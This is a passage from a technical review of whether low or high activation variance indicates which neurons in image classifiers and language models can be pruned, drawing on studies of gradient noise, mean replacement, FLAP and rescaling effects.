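Enough noise will drive the weight to zero even when the curvature is negative, meaning the loss would fall if the weight grew. Chen and colleagues use the example of a loss with two valleys, which in its simplest form is L = ¼(θ² − 1)². This loss is zero at θ = 1 and θ = −1. Between them, at θ = 0, it has a peak of 0.25, where the curvature is −1. Once ζ exceeds √2, or about 1.41, the weight settles on the peak. Gradient noise can thus eliminate a neuron that would have lowered the training loss.

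They also worked out the condition for a network that is just one neuron, w₂f(w₁x), trained with random noise of standard deviation a on the right answers. The neuron collapses if

f′(0) η a² / 2 > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ²

The right-hand side is the steepness of the best-fitting line through the origin for predicting y from x, so it measures how much the neuron could learn from the data. A neuron with a stronger pattern to learn can withstand more noise. For a tanh neuron with a steepness of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the noise has to exceed about 3.2.

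These derivations replace the discrete steps of training with a continuous process, so the effect should also be tested in real networks. Chen and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with ReLU replaced by GELU, a smoother function. They found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights. The same clusters appeared in the outgoing weights, as the theory requires. They then counted the independent neurons in each layer. They left out neurons whose weights were smaller than 10% of the layer's maximum, and counted two neurons as one if the distance between their weights was within 10% of the weights' size.

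Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the number of feature maps per layer doubles from 256 to 512, apparently because the wider layers had more neurons than necessary. The theory's noise term is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should have the same effect as a higher learning rate, but the effects of batch size were complicated.

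Losing neurons in this way seems to help generalisation. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. Networks that stayed at that rate for longer before dropping to 0.01 still ended with higher test accuracy, and they had fewer independent neurons when the rate dropped. This correlation fits the theory, but a long period at a high learning rate may well change other things too.

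Gradient noise produces both kinds of collapse, but variance is a good guide to a neuron's importance in only one of them. A vanished neuron has almost no activation, variance or effect, so ranking by variance correctly places it near the bottom. Copies vary as much as any useful neuron and rank just as high, yet removing one may have little effect on the network, as with h₁ and h₂ in the toy network.

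Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found no sign of vanishing connections, and the incoming weights of different neurons were nearly uncorrelated. But their layers had at most 12 neurons, compared with hundreds of feature maps in VGG-16, so their networks may have needed every neuron.

### Noise in the inputs and in the activations

Other kinds of noise also shape neurons, and their effects differ. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added random noise to small photographs and trained a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reproduce the clean versions. As they increased the noise, fewer neurons were active for any one image, but no neuron died. Each was inactive for most images and responded to some, unlike the neurons that vanish in stochastic collapse, which respond to none.

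This happens because the rectifier passes noise when a neuron is on and blocks it when the neuron is far below its threshold. Let t be the standard deviation of the noise before the rectifier. If the neuron's noise-free value is exactly at the threshold, the noise switches it on half of the time and adds 0.4t to its activation on average. If the noise-free value is 3t below the threshold, the noise switches it on about once in 740 times and adds only 0.0004t on average. Training therefore gives each neuron a negative bias that keeps it off by default. A neuron that has to be on does better well above the threshold, where noise rarely switches it off.

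Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. It helps if each neuron specialises in a distinct feature and ignores the rest of the image. Bricken and colleagues found that many neurons learned to detect edges at particular places and angles, like cells in the visual cortex, and that the neurons settled on features with high variance in the data. This gives some support to the idea that variance indicates importance, but the result depends on the task. The network was trained to minimise the squared error of its reconstruction, so omitting a feature increases the loss by that feature's variance. Training a classifier doesn't favour high-variance features in this way.

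A neuron that is rarely active can also have about the same variance as one that is often active. A neuron that outputs 10 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the others has a variance of 0.99, almost the same as h₁ in the toy network, which is on for half of them. But the rarely active neuron can affect the output on only 1% of inputs.

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the neurons at every training step, has nearly the opposite effect. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) analyses dropout as noise in a communication channel. If dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, and no neuron duplicates information held by others, a fraction (1 − D)^N of the capacity survives. With D at 20% and five layers, that is 33%. A redundant code, which spreads each piece of information over several neurons, can recover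 the erased information at every layer and keep 1 − D of the capacity, or 80%.

In an experiment on an image network, increasing dropout generally concentrated the variance of a layer's activations in fewer directions, meaning that more of its neurons varied together. Neurons in such a redundant layer can all have high variance, even though dropout has trained the network to work without any given one of them.

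### Adam and unusually large coordinates

The rule that turns gradients into steps also matters. People train most language models with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so the average step is about

η × SNR / √(1 + SNR²)

A weight moves by almost the full η per step when the ratio is 10 and by a tenth of η when it is 0.1, whatever the size of the gradient.

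Because Adam does this separately for each weight, its step depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights is a steady (1, 0.01), plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, whereas Adam moves equally far along both. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, both entries of the same gradient are about 0.7. Adam again moves equally far along both axes, but this step now points along the original first axis. Plain gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

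This may explain why a few positions in the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, often hold unusually large values. The residual stream is a long list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its results to, and almost nothing in the architecture favours one position in the list over any other direction. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally traced the effect to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. These coordinates are not strictly neurons, since they have no nonlinear function of their own, but Antverg and Belinkov counted the similar coordinates of multilingual BERT as neurons. Coordinates with large values can also have a large variance, which may come partly from the optimiser rather than the task.

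### Neurons that recur in other networks

If training determined arbitrarily what each neuron does, the neurons in one network should have no counterparts in another. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts in language models of up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They call neurons with counterparts Rosetta Neurons.

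To find them in two language models, they ran both models on the same text of about 10 million tokens (pieces of words). They computed the correlation between the activations of each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other, over all positions in the text, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. Two models can split the same text into different tokens, so the comparison used activations over the stretches between the boundaries that both models share. Correlation divides out each neuron's standard deviation, so a match depends only on when the neurons vary, not on how much.

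Some pairs will be each other's closest match by luck. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one model's activations, so that they were comparing responses to different text, they found only about 20 to 100 pairs, with no consistent growth in larger models. Untrained networks gave similarly few. The cleanest test used Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes with the same training data. They matched pairs of Pythia models that differed only in the random seed:

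| Pythia model (parameters) | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 13% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

The number of matches follows a power law, cx^α, where x is the number of neurons and α is 0.68 for these models. The exponent is between about 0.5 and 0.7 for vision models and for pairs of models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT. Because the exponent is below 1, larger networks have more matches, but the matches make up a smaller share of their neurons. At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%.

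The Pythia models also provide a check on the diffusion argument. If noise kept reshuffling the neurons' roles, fewer neurons should match between two separate runs as training continued. In the models with 160 million parameters, Dravid and colleagues counted 3,186 matches after 25,000 steps and 3,156 after 143,000. In the larger models, the count went from 5,154 to 5,178 over the same period. A steady count doesn't prove that the same neurons stayed matched throughout, but it is hard to reconcile with more than 100,000 steps of reshuffling.

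To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues suppose that a network has more features to represent than neurons, and that the feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. A feature's isolation score is the activation variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else, measured in the neuron that represents it best. If two networks both isolate a feature with score s, the correlation between their neurons for that feature is s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9. In this model, the total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons N, and each further increase in a feature's isolation is worth less. The best allocation then produces a number of well-isolated features proportional to N^(1/β). Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β from 2 down to about 1.4.

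The model can account for the exponent, but this doesn't really test the explanation, because nobody has measured β independently. The model also predicted that matched neurons become more selective in larger models while the others don't, and Dravid and colleagues found this in both language and vision models, using rough measures of selectivity. The model also shows a limitation of the variance score, since two neurons can have the same total variance even when 90% of it comes from a single feature in one and the other mixes dozens.

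One matched neuron, in layer 16 of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, responds specifically to the programming language JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in six languages, where they made up about 6% of the text. The selection scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the selection includes every JavaScript function and nothing else. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations were also on JavaScript, scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. The test shows what information the neuron's activation carries, but not whether the model relies on that information.

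Dravid and colleagues also ablated the Rosetta Neurons as a group. Performance dropped sharply, and they conclude that these recurring neurons are functionally important as a population. But the damage could come mostly from a few of them, or from removing many neurons that could have substituted for one another.

Over 90% of the neurons in the 160-million-parameter Pythia models have no match. Some may perform functions that the other network divides among its neurons differently, as in the better version of the arbitrariness argument. Others may be unmatched only because the rule is strict. If one network has two near-copies of a neuron and the other has one, at most one of the copies can be matched. Either way, lacking a counterpart does not make a neuron unimportant in its own network.

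## When low activation variance means a neuron can be replaced

If a neuron's activation barely varies, replacing it with its mean usually has little effect on the network's performance. A short calculation shows why, and under what conditions variance predicts the size of the effect. People who prune by variance remove thousands of neurons at once from networks that meet these conditions only roughly, so experiments are needed to test how well the prediction holds.

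### What it costs to hold a neuron constant

Consider one neuron with activation h, and a constant r that replaces it. On a given input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and k is the curvature, the rate at which g changes as h moves. For a small change, the loss on that input changes by about g(r − h) + ½k(r − h)². Writing E for the average over the dataset, we get

ΔL(r) ≈ E[ g(r − h) + ½k(r − h)² ]

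Asiaee derives several pruning scores from this approximation. If the average curvature is positive, the constant that minimises it is

r* = (E[kh] − E[g]) / E[k]

This is an average of the activations in which inputs with high curvature count for more, shifted by a correction for the average gradient. If g is zero on every input and k is the same on every input, r* is simply the mean m, and the cost is

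ΔL(m) ≈ ½k Var(h)

If k is also the same for every neuron, ranking neurons by this cost is the same as ranking them by activation variance.

These are strong assumptions. The gradient on a single input is zero only if no small change in the activation would improve the prediction for that input, and a trained network rarely achieves this for all its inputs at once. With mean replacement, however, a weaker condition is enough. The first-order term becomes

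E[g(m − h)] = m E[g] − E[gh] = −Cov(g, h)

so the gradients can be large on individual inputs, provided that they don't rise and fall with the activation.

Training tends to make this covariance vanish. Let v be the neuron's outgoing weights and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to y, where y = Vh + c as before. Then the gradient for the bias c is E[δ], the gradient for the outgoing weights is E[δh], and g = v·δ. Both gradients are zero at a stationary point, so E[g] = v·E[δ] = 0 and E[gh] = v·E[δh] = 0, and the covariance is zero. This requires that the neuron affect the loss only through y and that the loss be measured on the training data. Weight decay changes the result slightly. If it adds ½λ‖v‖² to the loss, the first-order term at the stationary point is λ‖v‖² instead of zero.

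The first toy network is not at a stationary point. Its weights are round numbers chosen by hand, and larger weights would still lower its loss. Fixing h₁ at its mean raises the loss by 0.198. The first-order term is 0.129 and the second-order term, which contains the variance, is 0.055. Their sum, 0.184, is close to the actual rise, but the variance term alone accounts for little more than a quarter of it.

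The curvature also differs between neurons, mainly because of their outgoing weights. Raising h by 1 moves y by v, so k = vᵀKv, where K is the table of curvatures with respect to y. Doubling a neuron's outgoing weights therefore quadruples k. If the loss is equally sensitive to every direction of y, the cost of mean replacement is proportional to

Var(h) ‖v‖²

Asiaee derives this score for the case where the next layer produces the network's outputs and the aim is to keep those outputs as close as possible to the originals. Unlike plain variance, the score doesn't change when one scales a ReLU neuron's activations by some factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor.

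### Replacing a neuron is not the same as deleting it

Suppose that a neuron has a single outgoing weight of 3, and that its activations on four inputs are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. The mean is 2.0 and the variance is 0.005. Mean replacement changes y by 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 (ignoring signs), which gives a mean squared error of 0.045. Setting the neuron to zero changes y by 6.0, 6.3, 5.7 and 6.0, which gives a mean squared error of 36.045. In general, the error from a constant r is

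‖v‖² [ Var(h) + (m − r)² ]

and here the second term adds 9 × 4 = 36 when r is zero. Low variance therefore justifies replacing a neuron with its mean, but it doesn't justify deleting it. Adding 3 × 2 = 6 to the next layer's bias does the replacement, and only then can one safely take the neuron out.

*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) defines a "mean replacement penalty", the change in loss when a unit's output is replaced by its mean. The paper uses the mean because this should change the loss less than setting the unit to zero would. Measuring the penalty for each of the almost 300,000 units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, is slow, so the paper offers a first-order approximation. The calculation above suggests a difficulty with such approximations, because at a stationary point the average first-order term is zero for every neuron and so can't rank them.

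### A guarantee for the worst case

The second-order formula is only an approximation, but for some networks we can also put a firm limit on the damage. Suppose that the nonlinear functions never have a slope above 1, as with ReLU, and that the weights of each later layer can lengthen a list of numbers by at most a fixed factor. Multiplying these factors together, and multiplying by the length of v, gives a constant K such that changing h by some amount d changes the network's output by at most K|d|. If the loss changes by at most G for each unit of change in the output, then

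ΔL(m) ≤ G K E|h − m| ≤ G K σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activation. For the logistic loss with one output, G is 1. The bound holds for a single neuron (for several, the bounds add up), and one must measure the mean, σ and the loss on the same inputs. It doesn't hold for squared error with unlimited outputs, because the slope of that loss has no maximum. It also needs modification for transformers, where the attention layers multiply activations by one another.

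For h₁ in the first toy network, the bound is 1 and the actual rise is about 0.2. The gap is usually much wider in deep networks. The neuron in the last example has σ = 0.071 and an outgoing weight of 3, so if it fed straight into a logistic loss, the bound would be 0.21. With five more layers that can each lengthen their input fourfold, the bound would be about 217, which is too large to be useful. A large σ also doesn't imply a large rise in the loss, because the bound is only an upper limit.

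### Removing many neurons at once

Pruning raises a further problem, because the costs of removing single neurons don't simply add up. If we replace a whole set of neurons with their means, the expected squared change in y is

Σᵢ Var(hᵢ)‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) vᵢ·vⱼ

The first toy network contains two neurons with identical activations, h₁ and h₂. Replacing either one alone gives a squared error of 1, but replacing both gives 4. If their outgoing weights had opposite signs, replacing both would give no error.

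Asiaee measured such interactions in a small image classifier, using random blocks of 32 neurons from the last hidden layer. The size of the interaction terms relative to the whole table of curvatures averaged 0.849, where 0 means no interactions and 1 means only interactions. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time leaves out these terms.

### Variance-Based Pruning

Berisha and colleagues apply mean replacement to image networks in three steps:

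1. They run the trained network on a set of images and keep a running mean and variance for each hidden neuron, measured after the nonlinear function.
2. They put the variances from all the blocks into a single ranking and remove the neurons at the bottom.
3. They multiply the mean of each removed neuron by its outgoing weights and add the result to the next layer's bias.

They then retrain the smaller network for 10 epochs, teaching it to imitate the original.

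They argue that variance is the optimal score for mean replacement because it equals the expected squared difference between a neuron's activation and its mean. This is true for the error in the activation itself, but the error in the next layer also depends on the outgoing weights, and the effect on the loss depends on its curvature as well. Using variance alone therefore has to be justified by experiments.

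Their main comparison uses DeiT-Base, which classifies 81.73% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly before pruning. The table gives its accuracy after they removed half its hidden neurons by different methods.

| Selection and replacement | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance, mean replacement | 66.40% | 80.99% |
| No variance-based selection, mean replacement | 55.19% | 80.23% |
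| Lowest variance, no mean replacement | 26.04% | 80.62% |
| Lowest variance before the nonlinear function | 0.43% | 77.92% |
| Magnitude | 0.37% | 78.88% |
| SNIP | 53.24% | 80.40% |

Before retraining, mean replacement matters more than the choice of neurons. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 40 points, while giving up variance-based selection lowers it by 11. Berisha and colleagues don't say what selection method replaced variance in the second row. If it was random, the network kept more than half of its accuracy when a random half of its hidden neurons were replaced with their means.

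The fourth row shows that it matters where the variance is measured. Suppose the weighted sums going into a ReLU neuron are −8, −6, −4 and −2. Their variance is 5, but the neuron outputs zero every time. Ranking neurons by the variance of their sums would keep this useless neuron and might remove one whose sums stay between 0.5 and 1.5, all of which reach the next layer. DeiT-Base uses GELU, which maps negative sums to a narrow range just below zero, so the effect is much the same. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an accuracy of 0.43% is not far above guessing.

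The last two rows are older scores adapted to remove whole neurons. Magnitude removes the smallest weights, and SNIP uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the loss is to each connection. Variance did better than both, but Berisha and colleagues don't specify whether the other two also used mean replacement. If SNIP didn't, its 53.24% should be compared with the 26.04% for variance without mean replacement, and SNIP was much better at identifying neurons that can simply be deleted.

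The method needs no retraining when pruning is milder. DeiT-Base had an accuracy of 80.87% with 20% of its hidden neurons removed, 75.78% with 40% removed, and 57.58% with 55% removed. Nearly 60% of the neurons account for only a tenth of the total variance. Removing the half with the lowest variance therefore removes less than a tenth of the total, but it lowers accuracy by 15 points. Replacing a single low-variance neuron does little harm, but replacing all of them together may do much more.

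### Variance in language models

An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced a similar method for language models, FLAP, in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*. They noticed that some activations in LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, hardly varied from one text to another. Their score is the activation variance times the squared length of the outgoing weights, as in the formula above, and they also add the means to the next bias. FLAP removes both hidden neurons and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Typical scores differ greatly between layers, so An and colleagues standardise them within each layer, separately for attention heads and hidden neurons, before ranking them all together. Berisha and colleagues, by contrast, compare raw variances across layers.

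Removing half of LLaMA-7B with FLAP, without retraining, raised its perplexity from 12.62 to 31.80. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With the baseline Wanda-sp, which scores a neuron by the overall size of its activations times the size of its weights, perplexity rose to 366.43.

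This looks like a triumph for variance, but An and colleagues also tried three scores with mean replacement in every case:

| Score | Same share removed from every layer | Shares set by standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size × outgoing weights | 84.79 | 34.09 |
| Variance | 55.41 | 33.33 |
| Variance × squared outgoing weights | 57.57 | 31.80 |

The first row uses the same score as Wanda-sp. Assuming the other settings match, mean replacement lowers perplexity from 366.43 to 84.79, and adjusting the share removed from each layer lowers it to 34.09. Switching to the variance score then lowers it only to 31.80. The choice of score matters more when every layer loses the same share. In that case, both variance scores do much better than activation size.

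The worked example suggests why. The error from setting a neuron to zero depends on its average squared activation, Var(h) + m². Replacing the neuron with its mean removes the m² part of this error, so a score based on size keeps neurons that have a large mean but hardly vary. In theory, a score should also include the outgoing weights, but in these results they help only in some settings.

Mean replacement can keep a model working even when variance isn't used to choose the neurons. *SARATHI* (Behera, Singh and colleagues, 2026) chooses neurons from the weights alone, by looking for weights that don't fit a simple pattern shared across the layer. It then adjusts the remaining weights and corrects the bias for the change in the average output. Removing 40% of the neurons in OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, gave a perplexity of 2,082 without the bias correction and 18.98 with it. With 30% removed,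 SARATHI's perplexity was 15.61, compared with 18.32 for FLAP, although FLAP doesn't adjust the remaining weights.

Some uses of variance are not based on the error from replacing a neuron with its mean. *RCPU* (2025) multiplies the variance by the size of the weights and the size of the activations to keep the columns that best preserve the direction of a layer's output. In *ACE*, Mi, Kong and colleagues (2025) use variance to score individual weights. They argue that a weight whose input varies more should count as less important, but their formula adds the variance to the importance score, so the weight counts as more important.

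### Variances change as neurons disappear

A neuron's variance depends partly on the neurons in earlier layers. If a neuron's only input is one earlier neuron and we fix that input at its mean, the later neuron becomes constant too, even if its variance was high when we ranked the neurons. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, therefore remove neurons in several steps and measure the variances again after each one. When they removed half of Qwen2.5-7B, the perplexity was 24.2, compared with more than 106 for FLAP in a single step. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it was 23.7 compared with 1,362. When they removed only 25%, the number of steps made little difference.

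Even so, the larger pruned model had lost most of its ability to answer questions. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 37.35%, compared with 65.42% for the original model and about 33% for guessing. The model pruned with FLAP scored 31.74%. A ranking that beats another at this level of pruning has avoided some very damaging removals, but it hasn't found half of the model that can be removed safely.

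The choice of text also matters, because activation variance depends on the dataset. Wu and colleagues compared a single source of text with a mixture of encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and mathematics. The mixture raised average accuracy from 35.90% to 37.35% when they removed half of the 14-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference when they removed a quarter (53.96% and 53.94%).

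Gradient-based rankings also shift during pruning. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, scored the neurons and attention heads of Llama models before pruning and rescored the remaining ones afterwards. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after removing 10% and 0.69 to 0.77 after removing 50%. Rankings changed most in the middle and mostly stayed the same at the top and bottom.

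They also found that perplexity can be a poor measure of what a model has lost through pruning. At 30% pruning, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while language-modelling performance, including perplexity, was the last to decline. The neurons that seem unimportant in FLAP's results are therefore unimportant for predicting text, but some may be needed for following instructions.

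### What retraining hides

Most people who prune a network retrain it afterwards, and they often judge a selection method by the final accuracy. In the DeiT-Base table, the six accuracies range from 0.37% to 66.40% before retraining, but from 77.92% to 80.99% after 10 epochs of it. Variance selection without mean replacement starts 29 points behind mean replacement without variance selection, but finishes slightly ahead of it. When Berisha and colleagues extended the retraining to 100 epochs, their method stayed ahead, but its lead shrank.

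Asiaee's benchmark is a more extreme case. The model, DeiT-Tiny, is a smaller relative of DeiT-Base and had an accuracy of 84.62% on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Asiaee removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the hidden neurons in the final block only, chosen by one of six methods, including variance, magnitude and random choice, then retrained the model for 10 epochs. Every result was within 0.7 points of the original accuracy. The highest accuracy, 85.30%, came from removing three quarters of the neurons at random, compared with 84.70% when the same number were selected by variance. Asiaee ran each combination only once, so differences this small don't establish that random choice is better.

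Before retraining, accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 84.6% whether neurons were chosen at random, by variance, by magnitude or by the score that includes outgoing weights. This block evidently has so many spare neurons that the choice hardly matters, so the good result for variance is not evidence that it finds the unimportant ones. This doesn't contradict the 11-point advantage for variance selection in DeiT-Base, where Berisha and colleagues removed neurons from every block.

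Retraining repaired large accuracy losses from two of Asiaee's other methods. One replaces each neuron with r*, the constant given by the second-order formula, instead of its mean. This should do at least as well as the mean, but accuracy before retraining fell to between 71.6% and 76.1%. Asiaee attributes such failures to interactions, because the method fits each constant as if the other neurons were still there. The other method replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of the remaining neurons, and accuracy before retraining fell to between 2.6% and 4.4%. With both methods, retraining brought accuracy back to the original level or slightly above it.

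Final accuracy therefore measures how well the remaining neurons can learn to compensate for the missing ones. Importance, as defined here, is the damage that removing a neuron does while all other weights stay fixed. An important neuron can still be pruned with little loss in final accuracy, because a few epochs of training are enough for the others to compensate. A test of whether variance predicts importance must compare accuracies before retraining, use the same replacement values for every selection method, and include random selection.

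Like retraining, adjusting the surviving weights to restore the original model's outputs can narrow the differences between selection methods. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares methods for removing individual weights from language models, with and without this adjustment. The more sophisticated methods have a clear advantage without it, but with it the differences disappear as the models get larger, and removing the smallest weights sometimes works as well as the best alternative.

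Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, asked how much of a pruned model's final quality comes from the original network. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it with various methods, and retrained on another 50 billion. The four methods that remove whole neurons, heads or layers ended with average accuracies between 64.4% and 66.5%. FLAP had the highest accuracy of the four, and its perplexity of 7.97 was the lowest of any method they tried.

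They then trained a network of the same shape as FLAP's from random weights. It reached only 57.7% with 50 billion tokens, so starting from the neurons that FLAP kept helped substantially. With all 250 billion tokens it reached 65.1%, 1.4 points below the pruned model, and its perplexity was 8.82. For the method that removes whole layers, the network trained from random weights scored higher than the pruned one, 66.2% against 64.4%.

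## Why high activation variance is not enough to show importance

A neuron's activation can vary a lot without the neuron being important, as with the idle neuron h₃ in the toy network. Its outgoing weight was exactly zero. That is rare in real networks, but variance can still be a poor guide to importance in them, partly because the scale of a neuron's activations is arbitrary.

### Variance depends on an arbitrary scale

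Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor s multiplies its output by s. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by s and divide its outgoing weights by s without changing any later value in the network. But this rescaling multiplies the variance of the neuron's activation by s².

Suppose two ReLU neurons, A and B, feed a single output. If their activations are uncorrelated, each adds its activation variance times its squared outgoing weight to the variance of the output.

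| Neuron | Activation variance | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B, rescaled by 10 | 25 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Ranking by variance puts A first, although B contributes 25 times as much. Rescaling B by a factor of 10 raises its variance to 25 and moves it ahead of A, but B still contributes 1.0 and removing it has the same effect as before. Any factor above 4 would reverse the ranking. Asiaee proves that suitable factors can put neurons with nonzero variance in any order without changing what the network computes.

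The rescaling symmetry is exact for ReLU but not for GELU. It also holds in LLaMA, where each hidden neuron multiplies a weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another weighted sum, because scaling the first sum scales the neuron's output by the same factor.

Asiaee tested the effect on two trained image classifiers, a small convolutional network with 256 neurons in its last hidden layer and a ResNet-56 with 64. Asiaee multiplied each neuron's activations by its own random factor and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, which left the outputs unchanged to within 0.00001. Asiaee then selected the top half of the neurons before and after this rescaling, and measured the overlap as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves share on average a quarter of all neurons and together cover three quarters, so the overlap expected by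 chance is about one third.

| Network | Range of factors | Variance | Magnitude | Variance × squared outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.01 to 100 | 0.346 | 0.359 | 1.000 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 to 10 | 0.371 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.01 to 100 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 1.000 |

When variance was the score, the two selections overlapped barely more than random ones would. The corrected score in the last column was bound to reach 1.000 because s² and 1/s² cancel. But training doesn't set scales at random over four orders of magnitude, so these results don't show how badly variance performs in practice.

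Training with weight decay actually favours a particular scale. If w is a neuron's list of incoming weights and v its list of outgoing weights, rescaling by s makes the penalty proportional to

s²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/s²

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so weight decay pushes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards the same overall size. A neuron with large incoming weights usually has a high variance, and under weight decay it tends to have large outgoing weights too, so the plain and corrected scores should often agree.

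### How much the corrected score gains

In networks that have not been rescaled, the gains are mostly small. Some of Asiaee's comparisons measure accuracy after pruning without retraining. For others, Asiaee copied the activations of randomly chosen neurons from a run on one image into a run on another, in both the original and the pruned network, and checked whether the two networks then chose the same class.

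| Network | Neurons kept in the pruned layer | Measure | Variance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 75% | Agreement | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Convolutional | 50% | Agreement | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 75% | Accuracy | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 50% | Accuracy | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| Digit classifier | 50% | Accuracy | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Small network for a logic problem | 25% | Accuracy | 95.1% | 98.7% |

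The two differences for the convolutional network are within the variation between runs. The gain was largest on the logic problem, but accuracy there varied by several points between runs. By comparison, after the most extreme rescaling of the convolutional network, agreement was 13 points higher with the corrected score than with plain variance.

The corrected score helped more when the data used to measure variance was unrepresentative. Asiaee computed the scores on images from only five of the ten classes and tested on all ten. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the pruned network's probabilities are from the original's, was 0.48 with the corrected score and 0.60 with variance.

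An and colleagues also found that using the outgoing weights helped only in some settings on the language model LLaMA-7B. The largest gain, a drop in perplexity from 48.87 to 38.31, came when they pruned every layer equally but set the shares of attention heads and hidden neurons by hand. The correction needs only the network's existing weights, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it counts every change to the next layer's input equally, whether or not the change affects the network's output.

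### What a network needs can take up little variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to give several independent answers about each input. This let them separate how strongly a network represents something from how much its answers depend on it. In the simplest case, the input was 32 binary digits and the network gave two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network computed both directly from its last hidden layer.

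They then used linear regression to predict every activation in that layer from one answer at a time, and calculated the fraction of the layer's variance that each answer explained. The easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

They also intervened on the activations to test whether the network uses this information, which a regression can't show. For each answer, they computed the difference between the layer's predicted activations for "yes" and for "no", then added or subtracted multiples of this difference on every test input. A large enough shift along the easy difference flipped the easy answer on every input without changing any hard answers. Shifts along the hard difference flipped the hard answers, and changed easy answers only when the shifts were extremely large. The small share of variance associated with the hard answer was therefore enough to control it completely.

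Flipping the hard answer took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one. Ten times the variance corresponds to about 3.2 times the distance between the "yes" and "no" activations. If the outgoing weights for the hard answer are 3.2 times as large, the network can separate its "yes" and "no" cases just as clearly. This is the same trade-off as between neurons A and B, but for patterns spread across a layer.

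In another experiment, closer to pruning by variance, they kept only the directions in which the layer's activations varied most. With two directions left, the network still always gave the easy answer correctly, but it could only guess the hard one with fewer than four. When they discarded the top directions instead, accuracy fell less on the hard answer than on the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that individual neurons had the same bias. Most responded to the easy answer, and even in neurons that carried information about the hard answer, more of the variance usually came from the easy one. A neuron's total variance in such a layer mainly reflects how strongly it responds to the easy answer, so it is a poor guide to which neurons matter for the hard answer. But the interventions changed whole patterns of activity, so they don't measure the importance of any one neuron.

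Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy answer first. Training on the hard answer first narrowed the gap. Another part comes from the measurement. A network can build the hard answer from various intermediate steps, and a regression on the final answer misses the variance of those steps. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression with all 16 combinations of the four relevant digits. The gap remained large when the network had learned both answers together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard one first. The 5% therefore understates how much of the layer's variance is involved in computing the hard answer.

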